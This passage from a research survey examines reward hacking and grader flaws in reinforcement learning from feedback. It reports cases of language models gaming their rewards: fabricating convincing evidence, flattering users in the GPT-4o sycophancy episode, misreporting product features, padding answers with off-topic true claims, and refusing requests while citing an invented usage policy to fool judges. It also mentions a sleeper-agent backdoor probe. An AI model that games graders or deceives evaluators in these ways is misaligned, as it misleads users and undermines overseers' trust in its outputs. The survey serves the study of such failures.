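How worrying this is depends on how large the errors can get. If no wrong answer scores more than 10 points above the right ones and $\beta = 1$, a kind of wrong answer that starts out rarer than about 1 in 22,000 cannot become the majority. Such limits are plausible when scores are light-tailed. But the threshold falls very fast as the penalty weakens, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it offers no practical protection.

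### A different penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reply that a guarantee is possible if developers measure distance differently. They replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - 1$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and under the reference policy, whereas the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. In the example above, the policy that gives a once-rare wrong answer 89% of the time has a KL divergence of 5.8 nats from the reference policy but a chi-squared divergence of 792, so a penalty on the chi-squared divergence is much harder to outweigh.

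Suppose the grader's scores have a correlation of $r$ with true reward on the reference policy's answers. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, the theorem is

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{score gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This is because the score equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder uncorrelated with true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, optimisation can raise the remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any score gain beyond the remainder's contribution must come from true reward. For example, if $r$ is 0.8 and the score rises by 2 standard deviations, true reward must have risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations when $\chi^2$ is 9, but may have fallen by as much as 0.5 when $\chi^2$ is 16.

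The theorem requires that the correlation be positive on the reference policy's answers and that the optimised policy give only answers that the reference policy could have given. It does not guarantee improvement when the right-hand side is negative. The result also concerns the average over prompts, so a grader can satisfy it and still fail on individual questions like the one with the hedged answer. In related theoretical work, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that the chi-squared divergence limits how far a reward model's accuracy on the reference policy's answers carries over to another policy, and builds a training method on that fact.

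In Laidlaw and colleagues' test on a language model, the reference policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training with no penalty reduced the true reward to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the advantage of the new chi-squared penalty is mostly theoretical so far. Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's weight by looking at the true reward, which a developer usually cannot do. Their "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, and they did not train on it directly because a policy could exploit it too.

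The guarantee also covers only a small amount of optimisation. For best-of-n the chi-squared divergence is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, which is about 1.3 for four answers and 49 for a hundred. If the scores on each prompt are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 with true reward, the theorem guarantees an improvement only up to about n = 20, and with a correlation of 0.5 only up to n = 5. These limits allow for the most harmful arrangement of errors, so true reward may well keep rising beyond them. To calculate even these limits, a developer must estimate the correlation, which requires true labels.

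## Whether training has made models more convincing than correct

Most experiments on overoptimisation compare one grader with another, so they don't show whether people would accept the wrong answers too. To find out, researchers need to know which answers are correct and have people judge a model's answers before and after training. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2024. Critics have since found serious problems in its set-up, but it can now be compared with several later cases, including a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew.

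### Human approval before and after training

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, the policy had to choose between two answers to a question from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), and argue for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had decided which answer was right, and the alternative was the wrong answer that had received the most votes. In the second, the policy had to write a Python program for a problem from APPS, a set of programming challenges.

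The researchers used PPO to train small policy models with 7 billion parameters. They ran the question-answering experiment twice, once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages (the task-specific reward model) and once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes (the general reward model). For programming, they used the rule that accepts any program that passes the two easiest tests.

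The researchers then hired people to judge 250 questions per task. For question answering, they recruited 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did acceptably in a trial. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each argument, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. They didn't know which model had written an answer. A correct verdict on an argument paid $3, and a wrong one paid $1.50.

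| Training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs, so the gap between human approval and accuracy grew almost as much as approval did. To keep the comparison fair, the last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

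Each additional approval raises the evaluators' error rate if the answer is wrong and lowers it if the answer is right. So if correctness did not change, the table shows how the new approvals were split between wrong and right answers. In programming, the approval and error rates rose by almost the same amount, so practically all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, approvals of wrong answers grew by about 11 points as a share of all answers, while approvals of right answers fell by about 5. The evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

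Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the first run, 76% in the second and nine of the ten programmers in the third, so a few gullible evaluators cannot explain the result. The programmers also spent slightly longer on each of the trained policy's programs than on each program from before training (558 seconds against 540). The programming result is the least statistically certain (p = 0.049) because only ten programmers took part.

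The evaluators' comments suggest how the policies persuaded them. Before training, the policy made up evidence, but some of it was nonsense, and an argument could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the made-up quotations and statistics looked relevant and the arguments were consistent. The trained policy's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the trained policy's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier policy's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

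Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness and had people judge 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than with the flawed graders. This suggests that the graders' flaws, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers more convincing.

### A probe that failed

Wrong answers that people miss might be detectable from activity inside the network. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input, and tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. The probe separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their trained programming policy, but even with the best settings they found, it did little better than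 guessing.

One possible reason is that the sleeper agent's activations differ depending on whether it is writing sound or flawed code, while an ordinary policy may have no internal sign that its program is wrong. Whatever the reason, a detector that catches deliberately trained deception may miss errors that training has made convincing by accident. An outside auditor usually could not run such a probe, because it requires access to the network's activations.

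### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll write in their ICLR Blogposts article that they set out to build on this experiment. In their reruns, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before reinforcement learning, the policy that Wen and colleagues released answered B 88.5% of the time. Each question has two possible answers, so a policy that ignores the question gets about half of them right, and accuracy could hardly rise.

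They traced the problem to the code, which cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that 86–88% lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward models received none of the story, so the policy could raise its score mainly by arguing plausibly.

To test this explanation, they gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model. They used a newer policy, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 could not process such long texts. They also had the policy reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. The training curve in their appendix starts lower, at 36%, and dips early, when many answers were incomplete.

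Several things had changed at once, so they ran a second version with the new policy and prompts but again without the full stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that most of the gain came from the stories. But accuracy no longer fell as the score rose, so the fall in their rerun of the original set-up must have depended on the older model or the older prompts, which they did not test separately.

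Chandna, Fluri and Carroll count this second version as free of reward hacking, which they define as the score going up while accuracy goes down. By that definition, a policy whose score rises while its accuracy stays at chance is not reward hacking, even though the gap between the two has widened. Wen and colleagues had reported approval rising while correctness stayed nearly flat, a pattern that can occur without accuracy falling.

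The new prompts may also have made the grader's job easier than a real rater's. They describe a checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, and they instruct the reward model not to trust the unverified ones. Made-up quotations were one of the main ways the original policy persuaded people. The improvement from 49% to 72% is therefore better evidence of what training can do with a well-informed grader than with a hurried one.

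Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had a small computing budget and reran only the experiment with the general reward model, without the human evaluators. They found that the code for the programming experiment, which they did not rerun, cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would be harder to read.

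### What survives the critique

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design. They argued that real raters have too little time to check long texts and that developers without large computing budgets cut off long inputs. A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but the main text does not discuss the omission, so readers had good reason to take the experiment for ordinary training.

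The reply is partly convincing. One of these passages takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so an evaluator with three minutes cannot read it all. But the evaluators had the passage and could look for a quotation in it, which the reward model could not do. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model also had a tool that marked genuine quotations. The reward model therefore had less information than the hurried raters it stood in for.

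Nobody has challenged the evaluators' verdicts or repeated the study, so its results with people have not been overturned. They show that training a policy against a grader that can only judge plausibility makes its wrong answers more convincing, even to new people who have the source text. Some real training probably relies on such graders, for instance raters who judge long research reports without opening the sources.

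The size of the effect in question answering is little evidence of what happens in training with a well-informed grader. Correctness failed to improve largely because of the set-up, though perhaps not entirely, since the policy that Wen and colleagues trained directly on correctness did improve. The programming result is better evidence, because that grader ran the programs and the policy saw most of the problems in full. But the grader was still weak, because it ran only two easy tests, and developers who can run more tests can fix this by running them.

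### When the model has the answer

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a policy that had the information it needed. An assistant based on Llama 3 8B helped a shopper choose between three products. Its prompt contained data about the products, while the shopper could see only the prices. The shopper wanted a particular feature, and the researchers varied whether the data showed that the cheapest product had it, showed that it did not, or left this unknown. They compared the assistant before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

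| What the data said about the feature | Assistant said the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so before RLHF the data supported 73% of the assistant's claims that a product had the feature. After RLHF, the data supported only 39% of these claims, and the assistant made them more than twice as often.

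Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and inferred its beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to the answers. These beliefs stayed largely intact, so the model seems to have retained the information in the data but stopped reporting it. This answers part of the objection to the earlier experiment, because this model could have given truthful answers. However, the training signal still rewarded pleasing the customer, and developers who pay annotators to check answers use a different signal.

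The researchers found the gap because they had written the product data themselves. A shopper would have found out only after buying the product, too late to affect a satisfaction rating given at the end of the conversation.

### An update that users liked

A version of this problem appeared in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

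OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and what users like. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and such feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse.

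Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, and a small share of users seemed to like it in a trial. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

A few testers had sensed the problem before the release. By Sunday 27 April, after watching people use the new version for two days, OpenAI had also concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, about three days after the release began, and on Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acted faster than the companies in the other cases here, but only after an enormous number of users had been exposed to the new version.

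The trial could not have settled the matter, because it measured approval, and the update had trained the model partly to win approval. A larger trial would only have measured approval more precisely. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, so a longer trial might have helped if users tire of flattery.

The episode is good evidence that optimising for user approval can harm a commercial model without the developer's tests showing it. But it doesn't measure the gap, because OpenAI published no accuracy figures from before and after the update, and a model can flatter people without making factual mistakes. The episode also involved user feedback, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll regard as importantly different from the annotator feedback used in standard RLHF.

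### Scoring by checklist

Some developers now try to avoid a single impression of quality by giving the grader a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share met, weighted by importance:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. A medical rubric might give the most weight to naming the right drug and less to advising a visit to a doctor.

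In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy in this way on medical and scientific questions. The judge was the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three much more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but the policy never trained on the panel's grades.

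With the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's reward rose much less and levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. The share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

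Part of the rise in these percentages may come from random mistakes by the judge and not from the policy exploiting it. A judge that makes random mistakes will wrongly credit some criteria at one check and not at the next, even if the policy doesn't change. Once real improvement slows, these mistakes make up more of the new credits. The rising reward with a flat panel score is clearer evidence. So is the result on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics by doctors. There, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

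The judges' mistakes were mostly ordinary. They credited criteria that an answer only partly met, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. A better judge therefore reduces this part of the gap but still makes the same kinds of mistakes.

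A strong judge does not help with what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

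The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid, such as false statements. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer needs, but not every error it might make. As training went on, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more wrong ones. Mahmoud and colleagues have not shown that the rubrics' imbalance caused these changes, and they trained each version only once.

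The panel's judgements showed the decline only when the researchers asked for them without the rubric. Anyone relying on the training reward would have kept going, because with both judges it was highest at or near the end of training. The researchers also propose a warning sign that needs no other judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks while the policy is still learning to follow the rubric, and it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. A developer can use this to decide when to stop, but since it measures progress towards the rubric, it presumably cannot reveal what the rubric omits.

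### When the second judge fails too

All of this relies on a panel of language models, and a policy can learn to fool judges that played no part in its training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold grader and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Training a policy against judges that scored answers directly produced the familiar pattern, in which the judges' scores rose and the gold grader's fell. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the gold grader's scores rose too, so the method seemed to have worked.

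When the researchers read the answers, they found that the trained model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had learned to refuse requests. Its answers cited a usage policy made up to suit the request, stated that the request broke it, and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. In the creative writing category of Arena-Hard-V2, a public test judged by GPT-4.1, these answers beat those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the small model above several leading systems of 2025.

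Human readers saw at once that a refusal was not a story, something two strong judges had missed. This is the reverse of what happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment. But the readers caught the problem only after training was complete and both the gold grader and a public test had approved the result. Liu and colleagues had expected tricks of this sort and had written the gold grader's instructions to guard against them.

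Such behaviour may be detectable during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge so that researchers can see when a policy begins to exploit them and test automatic detectors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable graders, reports on experiments with eight planted biases. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. An auditing agent that did not see the judge flagged all six runs. Planted biases may be easier to recognise than natural ones, just as the sleeper agent was easier to detect than the policy that Wen and colleagues trained.

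### Rewards for true claims

Developers can also reward factual accuracy directly. They have a language model split each answer into claims and look for evidence for each one, then reward the policy for supported claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared five methods for making models more factual, most of which were reported to produce clear gains. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. When they applied all five methods to the same 8-billion-parameter model and tested them in the same way, they found almost no improvement over the original model.

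One of the methods, FactGRPO, shows how a reward for true statements can miss its purpose. If an answer contains $T$ claims, of which $S$ have support, the main part of the reward is

$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

A biography with ten claims, five of them supported, gets a reward of 5/11, or 0.45. If the policy adds ten true sentences about the history of the subject's home town, the reward rises to 15/21, or 0.71, even though the five unsupported claims remain and the reader learns nothing more about the subject. A separate relevance term was too weak to prevent this. In the comparison, the reward rose with the number of true but off-topic claims, and 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies contained such claims.

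That doesn't prove that training taught the model to pad its answers. Across the methods that produced long answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained off-topic claims, and FactGRPO was at the low end. Amatya and colleagues also trained it for only a tenth of the published number of steps, and the reward stayed flat. They found that a policy could raise the reward by padding its answers, but longer training might or might not lead it to do so.

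Other methods produced odd results for similar reasons. FAITH's reward favours short answers, and after training the average number of claims in its model's biographies fell from 27.6 to 0.6. The model had the highest share of supported claims of all because it made almost no claims. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its accuracy fell from 41.6% to 17.0%, and FactGRPO's was 23.1%. A released version of another method, KnowRL, declined most questions in a test of short factual answers, and its score improved because the metric excluded those questions.

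The usual tests of factual accuracy did not reveal the padding, because they also count supported claims whether or not they are relevant. When the researchers removed off-topic claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions. These figures are upper limits, because when two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand, they agreed with only 55% of the automatic filter's removals.

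The comparison used one small model and less training than the original papers, so it cannot show that the methods never work. Still, doubtful gains can go unchallenged for a long time. Two of the five methods date from 2024, and nobody had independently reproduced any of the five until October 2026. The team had to rebuild much of the training because some developers released no code and others released settings that differed from those in their papers.

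## What tests on fixed sets of answers can reveal

Tests on fixed sets of answers suit outside auditors because anyone who can submit answers to a grader and read the scores can run them. They also cost a small fraction of what it costs to train a policy. Some measure how often a grader picks the right answer. Others examine what affects its scores, or whether its stated reasons are sound.

### How rankings test for factual errors

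*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used ranking of reward models, measured how often a model gave the better of two answers the higher score. *RewardBench 2* offers four answers per prompt, and in most domains only one is right, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. The leading models on *RewardBench* score at least 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2*.

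Of the 1,865 prompts, 475 test whether a grader can spot factual errors. The researchers put questions to nine language models, both normally and with a hidden instruction to include subtle mistakes. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers grouped one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. The researchers discarded the items on which it disagreed with GPT-4o, about 30% of the total.

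| Grader | Factual errors | Average of six domains |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (72 billion parameters) | 87.2% | 82.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 77.7% |

These graders date from 2025, and newer ones do better. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split the items into pairs, and the chat version of GPT-5 judged 93.4% of the pairs correctly. Judging a pair is easier than finding the right answer among four, which a grader with that accuracy would do about 81% of the time if its errors were independent.

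RewardBench 2 also compares factual items built only from natural mistakes with items built only from planted ones. The natural mistakes were harder for graders, probably because a language model told to add a mistake writes something to which it would otherwise assign a low probability. In an item about cricket, for example, one wrong answer invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six. A reward model starts out as a language model, so the invention is probably improbable under that model too, whereas a natural mistake was plausible under some language model. Reward models also slightly favour answers written by the model they were built from, and this preference may extend to that model's mistakes.

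More than half of the factual items use planted mistakes, because natural mistakes alone would have given too few items. A policy in training mostly makes natural mistakes, so the scores probably overstate how well these graders would catch them. The labelling adds to the problem, because an answer counts as accurate if both GPT-4o and Claude miss its mistake, and the discarded items were probably among the hardest.

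### Pitting style against correctness

In ordinary test items, the right answer may also be the better written one, so a grader can succeed by judging style. *RM-Bench* (2024) separates correctness from style. Each prompt has a right answer and a subtly wrong one, both written in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. This allows nine comparisons per prompt. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A grader that ignored style would do equally well at every level of difficulty.

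Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested eight open reward models on the hard level. On chat questions, seven of the eight chose the wrong answer more than two-thirds of the time. One of the seven, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right on 32.6% of the hard chat pairs, but its chat average over all three levels is 69.5%, according to figures quoted in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). An auditor who saw only the average would think this model fairly reliable.

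Liu, Bo and colleagues also built a test, RewardHackBench, in which the paired answers have nearly the same length and structure but differ in substance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer to introduce one fault, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The test also includes general questions from an older benchmark. The eight reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs.

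Those averages hide some severe failures. In one category, each pair contains a good answer and the same answer with its appropriate caveats removed. The reward model GRM-Llama-3.2-3B preferred the version without caveats 79% of the time, although it was right on at least 98% of pairs in two other categories. The category has only about 70 pairs, so the 79% could be off by about 10 percentage points, but the failure is far too large to be due to chance.

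Fixed tests can also show the side effects of a repair. Liu, Bo and colleagues edited the last layer of the same reward model to make it less sensitive to such faults. Its accuracy on the group of categories that includes missing caveats rose from 64.8% to 89.5%. On the hard level of RM-Bench, its accuracy rose from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on mathematics.

Outsiders can't properly run even these simple tests on some graders. A policy trained with direct preference optimisation can also serve as a grader, scoring an answer by how much more likely it is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. Without the reference policy, the accuracy of one such grader on *RM-Bench* fell from 62.1% to 54.4%, and that of another from 58.8% to 44.6%. *RewardBench* points out that some developers who release such models don't clearly document which reference policy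 they used.

### Rewriting an answer twice

A benchmark can show that a grader fails without showing which features of the answers affected its scores. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers, for example, does not isolate the effect of length, because long answers may also be better researched.

An auditor can instead have a language model rewrite each answer to change only the feature in question, and compare the scores before and after. But language models also correct other things, which can make the comparison misleading. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) took film reviews, added typos only to those beginning with a vowel, and had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so starting with a vowel seemed to lower the score by 2 points.

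Their remedy is to rewrite the answer a second time, back to its original state, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. For an answer $y$ that has the feature, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0), 1)\bigr) - R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the grader's score, $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is the answer rewritten to remove the feature, and the outer rewrite puts it back. The film review scored −5.6 after the second rewrite as well, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero. Both rewrites lack typos, so the typos no longer affect the comparison. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from a single rewrite and from simple averages moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

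On several leading reward models of the time, double rewriting also gave much smaller effects for length than simple averages did, so part of the apparent preference for long answers came from the test data. According to Reber and colleagues, a reward model built to correct another model's length bias improved on it less than it seemed to, and may have started to penalise complexity.

Double rewriting gives the right estimate on average if its side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has the feature. Rewrites that change how confident an answer sounds may not meet the first condition. A language model that makes an answer sound more certain may delete a qualification that contained real information, and may not add anything comparable when it makes the answer sound less certain. Fixed edits, such as Fein and colleagues'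 single hedging phrase, avoid this problem but cover a much narrower range of wording.

### Testing for a systematic loss of confidence

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether small changes to a prompt or its answers systematically weaken a reward model's judgement, even where it still picks the right answer. The test makes one of ten changes and measures how much confidence the model loses on each pair of answers, where confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability it assigns to the better answer. Five changes affect the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five affect the answers, such as synonyms, added formatting or translation into another language.

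To find out whether an average loss could be chance, they randomly flip the signs of the individual losses many times. If the change had no systematic effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, and the flipped data would often show an average as large as the real one. With $B$ rounds of flipping, of which $c$ give a result at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}$$

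If none of 999 rounds matches the real result, $p$ is 0.001. The method also corrects for running many tests at once, since some would otherwise look significant by chance.

Zang and colleagues applied the test to 26 reward models on the chat questions from RM-Bench. Their table shows a significant loss under at least one change for 22 of them, although the text reports 21 failures. All 22 lost confidence when the answers were translated, and 20 did when synonyms replaced some words. Changes to the prompt did less damage. The losses were much smaller on mathematics and programming than on chat and safety questions.

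Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, lost confidence under six of the ten changes, while four other reward models showed no significant loss. The test measures only this loss, and a reward model that gave every answer a 50% chance would show none, so the result doesn't mean those four are better graders.

The size of an effect is also easy to misread. Zang and colleagues divide the average loss by the standard deviation of the losses, so a loss of about 1 point on nearly every pair can count as larger than an average loss of 10 points that varies widely. Some of the lost confidence may also be justified, because swapping in synonyms can change what an answer means.

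### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A grader that chooses between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, whereas a solver of math problems rarely reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, because there are so many possible answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two tasks and found that models often picked the better of two answers while giving a flawed critique. When a grader explains its verdicts, auditors can therefore check the explanations as well as the verdicts.

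Wang and colleagues turned this into a measure called rationale consistency. They started from a public dataset in which experts compare two answers and explain their choice. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific reasons. The grader under test then listed its own five most important reasons, and another language model matched them to the experts', with each reason usable only once. If the experts gave $H_k$ reasons for pair $k$ and the grader's reasons matched $S_k$ of them, then over $N$ pairs

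$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that the experts preferred. The larger model, o3, identified that the other answer exceeded the limit and never named the product, and it matched three of the experts' four reasons. o3-mini matched none of them. It cited the preferred answer's emojis and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", but did not check the length.

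Among the 19 language models tested, o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two were about equally accurate. Even the best models scored only about 40%. This score is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often a second group of experts would give the same reasons for a pair, and a grader can have good reasons that the experts didn't mention. The differences between models are more reliable, because two quite different language models matched the graders' reasons to the experts' and produced almost identical scores.

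Training on verdicts alone made the grader's reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the researchers also rewarded the grader for matching the experts' reasons, consistency rose to 37.2%. They call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but their results give no evidence that the graders intend to deceive anyone.

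Lai and colleagues measured the share of a grader's correct verdicts whose reasons miss the decisive point. On RewardBench 2, this was 3.4% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, 16.2% for GPT-OSS-120B and 36.7% for RRM-32B, a specialised grader. Gemini 3 Pro did best, at 1.7%, but it had also written most of the reference explanations and judged whether the other graders' reasons matched them.

These measures compare a grader's reasons with those of people or another language model, so if the reference explanation misses a factual error, a grader that misses it too will score well. The reasons a grader writes also may not be what produced its verdict.

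### Whether test scores predict the trained policy

An auditor who tests a reward model usually wants to know what will happen when a developer optimises against it. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a good guide for best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of several answers. *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Of the six domains in RewardBench 2, scores for factual accuracy best predicted the quality of the choices.

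The experiment covers only mild optimisation, since best-of-16 moves the policy about 1.8 nats. The researchers also chose a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that a reward model's choice made little difference.

Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. The researchers trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged its scores across nine benchmarks. Before training, the policy scored 54.1.

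| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that matched the policy | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones that matched the policy | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built from a different model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, barely improved the policy, raising it to 54.5, while one that scored 49.8 raised it to 60.2. Without the three poor reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and final policy is about −0.7. The comparison included reward models that didn't match the policy, and those happened to score well, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Among the nine that matched, accuracy made almost no difference to the final policy.

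The benchmark could identify very poor reward models, but among the rest, the match between reward model and policy mattered more than accuracy. An outside auditor may not know which policy a developer plans to train. The reported figures also come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they leave out any decline from training too long.

Other rankings would not have exposed the mismatched reward models, which did well on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the original RewardBench. Across the same 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.96 with those on RM-Bench and 0.97 with those on the original RewardBench, so an auditor who runs several such benchmarks is mostly repeating the same measurement.

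Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that the reward model ranked highest on a benchmark may not give the best results in use. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on a larger mixture of data came first on RewardBench, but 70-billion-parameter reward models did best at choosing among 16 answers. Using the improved reward models in PPO improved the policies surprisingly little.

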